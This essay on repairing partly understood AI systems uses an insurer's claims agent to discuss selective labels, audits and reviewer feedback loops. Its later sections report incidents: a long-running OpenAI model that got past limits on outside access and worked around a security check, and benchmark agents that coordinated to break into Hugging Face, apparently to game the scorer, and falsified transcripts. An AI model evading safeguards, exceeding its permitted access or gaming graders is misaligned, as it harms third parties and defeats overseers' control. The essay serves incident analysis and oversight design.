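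The most serious limit is that experts don't speak for the people affected. Patients had no direct part in designing Sepsis Watch. An ethics board and the hospital's ordinary care represented their interests, and Sendak and colleagues accept that a tool that dealt with patients more directly would need more. Experts also have their own interests. Some of Duke's doctors feared they could be sued for malpractice if they decided not to act on an alert. A claims manager who sets the standard for refusal letters might prefer short ones that give customers little to argue with.

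Staff and engineers should therefore each be able to set the minimum explanation for their own work, but neither group should be able to lower the standard for what the customer gets. The insurer has to meet any minimum the law sets for her. If the law sets none, the test with outsiders in the sixth step gives her interests some weight, although a few volunteers reading an invented case have less at stake than a customer whose home is missing a ceiling.

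A decision may be unacceptable even when everyone understands the explanation for it. In 2020, students in England learned that a simple algorithm had helped set their exam grades, and that it favoured pupils at richer schools by giving weight to each school's past results. They understood the explanation and protested in cities around the country. Experts could have certified it as clear and faithful, but that would not have answered the students' objection to the method.

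## Correcting and improving a system that is only partly understood

The insurer can correct a wrongful refusal without knowing what caused it, by paying the claim. To keep the agent from refusing the next customer on the same bad grounds, the insurer has to learn from the mistake. Most of what it can learn comes from the cases its staff reviewed and the decisions they overturned.

### What an override can teach

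Each time the claims manager overturns a refusal, she creates a corrected example. Engineers can count these examples by type, which is how the insurer learned that staff overturn 22 of 60 corrosion refusals. They can also keep the examples as test cases for the next version of the agent, or train the agent on them.

The agent can learn the wrong lesson from an example if it isn't told why she disagreed. She paid for the fallen ceiling because the plumber told her on the phone that the pipe had burst overnight. If engineers give the agent the file and the answer "pay", but not the phone call, it may learn that corrosion is a reason to pay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem with judges, who may know things about a defendant that aren't in the court's data.

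The manager should therefore record her reason as well as her decision. If the agent misread a document, the agent has a fault. If a fact was missing, the insurer needs to ask plumbers a better question. If she read the clause differently, the insurer has to decide what the clause means. If she paid the claim out of kindness, engineers should not change the agent.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In machine learning, a *label* is the right answer attached to a past case. Labels are *selective* when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this with bail, the main example in 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Courts see what released defendants do but not what detained defendants would have done, as Lazar also noted. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a similar example from child welfare, where agencies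 learn some outcomes, such as foster care placement, only for the reports they chose to investigate.

The insurer has this problem with refusals. Suppose the agent refuses 100 corrosion claims without review, 37 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the wronged customers appeals. The insurer will record about four mistakes, an error rate of 4% instead of 37%. If it uses those records to set its threshold for review, it may stop reviewing the claims that most need it.

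Retraining on such records can make the problem permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a model that scores applicants and accepts those above a cut-off, where outcomes are known only for the people accepted. If a lender's model wrongly gives every applicant from some group a low score, the lender never sees any of them repay a loan, so its new data contain no sign of the mistake.

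Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving more weight to the observed cases that resemble them. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail here, even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if the agent refuses every claim that mentions corrosion, it leaves no paid corrosion claims to give more weight to.

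*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* needs two assumptions to get a single answer from selective labels. Among cases that look alike in the data, the chance of seeing the outcome must not depend on what the outcome is. Every kind of case must also have some chance of having its outcome seen. Appeals probably violate the first assumption, since a customer with a strong case is more likely to appeal. An audit that picks cases at random satisfies both assumptions if the auditors can find the right answer.

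### When a reviewer's mistake becomes the right answer

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert judgement for cases where nobody observed the outcome. If experienced staff consistently make the same decision on a certain kind of case, engineers can treat that decision as the label.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this idea in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline. Methods that learned from outcomes did worse when outcomes were visible only for the reports that staff had passed on for investigation. The drop was especially large for the learning-to-defer method proposed by Madras and colleagues. Combining outcomes with consistent expert decisions worked best, except in the approach's known failure mode, where experts agree but are wrong. For example, claims handlers who trained together may all wrongly believe that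 corroded pipes leak slowly.

A single reviewer's decisions are even less reliable. Suppose the agent escalates 500 cases and is wrong about 100. The manager catches 40 of those mistakes and overturns 8 of the 400 sound decisions. If engineers treat her verdicts as correct, 68 of the 500 labels are false, including 60 where the agent's mistake is labeled as correct. After retraining, the agent will probably agree with her more often, which the insurer could easily take for an improvement.

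*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how this could turn into a feedback loop in which "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, and the developer counts her approval as success. Training then favours output that wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans, which makes her next review more superficial. This can happen even if the developer wants well-checked decisions, because the training measures approval instead.

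For example, suppose the manager signs 97% of refusals that come with a persuasive note and 90% of those that come with a checkable one. Training on her signatures then favours persuasive notes, even if the extra seven percentage points are all mistakes she would have caught with a checkable note.

The paper calls the whole loop "potential" and does not report a case of it, although there is some evidence for the separate steps, since reviewers do tire and users tend to prefer agreeable models. To look for the loop, the paper suggests that an organisation check whether reviewers disagree less as the work gets harder, and whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. The organisation can also compare the agent's summaries with the raw logs, or give the agent an impossible job, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports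 that it can't.

The paper proposes using approvals in training only if someone checks them against an independent measure of oversight quality. For the insurer, the simplest version is to train the agent on claims that staff settled from scratch and leave out the refusals they only signed.

### Auditing the cases that never escalate

Reviewers can't correct an agent's confident mistakes if those cases never reach them. Suppose the agent works for a large insurer and handles 10,000 cases a day, of which 500 escalate and 9,500 don't. If 0.5% of the 9,500 are wrong, then

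*unseen errors per day = 9,500 × 0.005 = 47.5*

or 47 or 48 errors on a typical day. The escalated cases say little about these. If 100 of the 500 are wrong, the error rate in the queue is 20%, which is 40 times the rate outside it.

Each day, the insurer could have staff settle 95 of the 9,500 cases again, chosen at random. In 30 days they would examine 2,850 cases and find about 14 errors. That would put the true error rate at roughly 0.3% to 0.8%, or about 25 to 80 errors a day.

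This audit offers almost no protection, because it misses about 1,410 of the month's 1,425 errors. It is also slow to detect changes in the error rate. If an update doubled the rate, a month's audit would find about 28 errors instead of 14, which is only just enough to tell the two rates apart. A week's audit would find about seven instead of three, which could easily be chance. The results also depend on how well the auditors spot mistakes. If they start from the agent's answer and notice only half its mistakes, they will find seven in a month and report an error rate of 0.25%, half the true rate.

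The audit also cannot show why the errors occur. The 14 files may have no obvious feature in common, or they may share several. If most of them involve corrosion, an old house and a badly scanned invoice, any of the three could be the cause.

The insurer can learn more about a suspected weakness by auditing it more heavily. Say 300 of the 9,500 daily cases involve corrosion, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong. If staff audit 30 corrosion cases and 65 others each day, they will find about 45 corrosion errors and seven other errors in a month. Those 52 errors in 2,850 audited cases would suggest an error rate of 1.8%, which is too high because corrosion cases are overrepresented in the audit. Counting each audited corrosion case as 10 cases and each other audited case as about 142 brings the estimate back to about 0.5%. Staff still need to audit the 65 other cases, because only those are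 likely to reveal a weakness that nobody suspects.

### Repairs with and without a known cause

With 45 wrongful corrosion refusals in hand, the insurer can do a good deal without knowing what went wrong inside the agent:

| Repair | What the insurer has to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the agent on the failures | The right answer in each case | The agent learns to pay whenever it sees "corrosion", or gets worse at something else |
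| Narrow its permissions | Which action does the harm | Staff have to take over every refusal under that exclusion |
| Add a trigger for review | A visible sign that the bad cases share | The trigger misses invoices that say "rust", and the queue gets longer |
| Roll back to an earlier version | When the errors began | Old faults return, and nothing improves if the errors were always there |

Finding the cause would show the insurer how far the fault extends. The agent may treat corrosion as proof of a slow leak, it may drop the words "burst overnight" when it summarises an invoice, or an earlier refusal in the customer's file may have biased it against her. Each could produce the same 45 refusals.

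Engineers could tell these causes apart by replaying the claims with one thing changed at a time. If giving the agent the full invoice instead of the summary fixes most of the refusals, the summary was the cause. In that case, summaries that dropped other words have probably caused errors in storm and theft claims too, and a trigger for "corrosion" would never have caught those. If the cause is the agent's understanding of corrosion, the engineers may still have to retrain it and hope that works, as Buijsman warned.

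It makes sense to contain the harm first, because the insurer can add a trigger or withdraw a permission in an afternoon, while the search for a cause may take weeks and still fail.

Engineers need to test any repair on cases they didn't use to make it. They could train the agent on 23 of the wrongful refusals and keep 22 for the test, along with a set of corrosion claims that the agent was right to refuse. If the retrained agent pays 20 of the 22 but also pays half of the claims it should refuse, it has learned to pay for corrosion but not to tell a burst from a slow leak.

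### Whether explanations help developers find faults

Explanations might speed up the search for a cause. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by building image classifiers with known faults and checking whether feature attributions revealed them.

To create one fault, the researchers put every bird in the training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The attributions showed this fault by highlighting the background. To create another, the researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures. The attributions were little use for this fault, because the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a classifier that had learned the right label for it.

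Then 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. They saw pictures, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of attribution map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Depending on the kind of map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. They gave the model trained on wrong labels lower ratings, with medians of 1 or 2, but they rejected it mainly because its predictions were wrong.

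So testers found a fault easily when it showed in the output, but hesitated when only the explanation showed it. That is discouraging, since the second kind of fault is the kind they need explanations to find. But the testers had no chance to follow up their suspicions. A developer who sees a highlighted sky can test the model on birds in front of bamboo to find out whether it relies on the sky.

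*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that the earlier tests assumed the fault was known in advance. It argues that finding an unknown misleading signal is harder, and shows that a straightforward use of these explanation methods may fail to do it. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports more encouraging results. Its tests of faithfulness helped to identify the explanation method most likely to expose a misleading signal, though here too the researchers had planted the signal.

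The evidence therefore supports using attributions more for checking a suspicion than for forming one. An engineer who already suspects that the word "corrosion" is the problem can use them to check whether it counted heavily. If she has no suspicion, she will probably learn more from the 14 wrong decisions in the audit. Nearly all of this research concerns image classifiers, so it provides little evidence about an agent that takes 40 steps.

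### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes repairing a model whose behaviour the company only partly understood. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and had given some staff access to it. The model then did things that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent about an hour getting past the limits on its outside access, a point at which earlier models had given up. In another case, it worked around a security check and said so openly, both to the user and in its reasoning.

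OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run instead of judging each action separately, and that can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

Of the changes described here, the training on memory comes closest to fixing a cause. OpenAI had noticed that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and it reports that a model trained to remember them kept to its intended behaviour for longer. But forgetting can't explain every failure, since a model that writes that it is getting around a security check hasn't forgotten the check.

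To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, but that seems a poor reason to rate it as low severity. OpenAI also warns that replaying a situation doesn't always produce the same behavior, so a replay without misbehavior may be due to chance.

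OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since. It published no counts, and an outsider can't tell which of the four changes helped. Still, the sequence was sensible for a system that nobody can fully explain. OpenAI started with a few users, stopped when something went wrong, tested the repairs on the actual failures, and restored only part of the access.

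### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

On the day it published that account, OpenAI concluded that some of its other agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In six days at OpenAI, they studied about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and a message board the agents had improvised. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

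The investigators were less sure why the agents joined. An AI model sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the program that scored the test, or information about it, and 89 as wanting a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

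OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead mainly describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. If that was their aim, OpenAI should guard the solutions better, but if they wanted to fool the scorer, it should look at what they believed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues have a good argument that they wanted to fool the scorer, since the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but thought the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, the scorer would not have checked.

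OpenAI suggests several contributing causes, the first of which is impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved before. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. The figures are equally consistent with the agents having run out of permitted things to try.

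Persistence is another suspected cause, since agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Reviews of old training runs showed that cheating, probing of the surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all increased as training went on. The basic mechanism is the same as in the feedback loop, except that a flawed automated grader replaces the tired reviewer.

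These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly correlational. To show that rewarded cheating caused the attack, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same test. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

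The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as the investigators could see, only in small and obvious tests.

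OpenAI has better evidence that one fix works than it has for any of the causes. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems during this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives to customers. OpenAI can use this fix without knowing which part of that setup made the difference, but it can't be sure the effect will carry over to a new model or a different task.

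It also says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert doesn't guarantee a response. On 27 June a security tool had flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

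The most useful change may therefore be making a pause the default. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer have to understand what the agents are doing before stopping them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. This access would let them change one suspected cause at a time, as the insurer's engineers would with a refused claim. Official methods are still undeveloped. *Incident Analysis for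 AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis, but the EU had not yet described how to do one.

One of the investigators' findings suggests a fix that doesn't require settling the cause. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some wrote that it wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to reach anyone. Developers can give agents a way to report what other agents are doing, and train and test them on using it.
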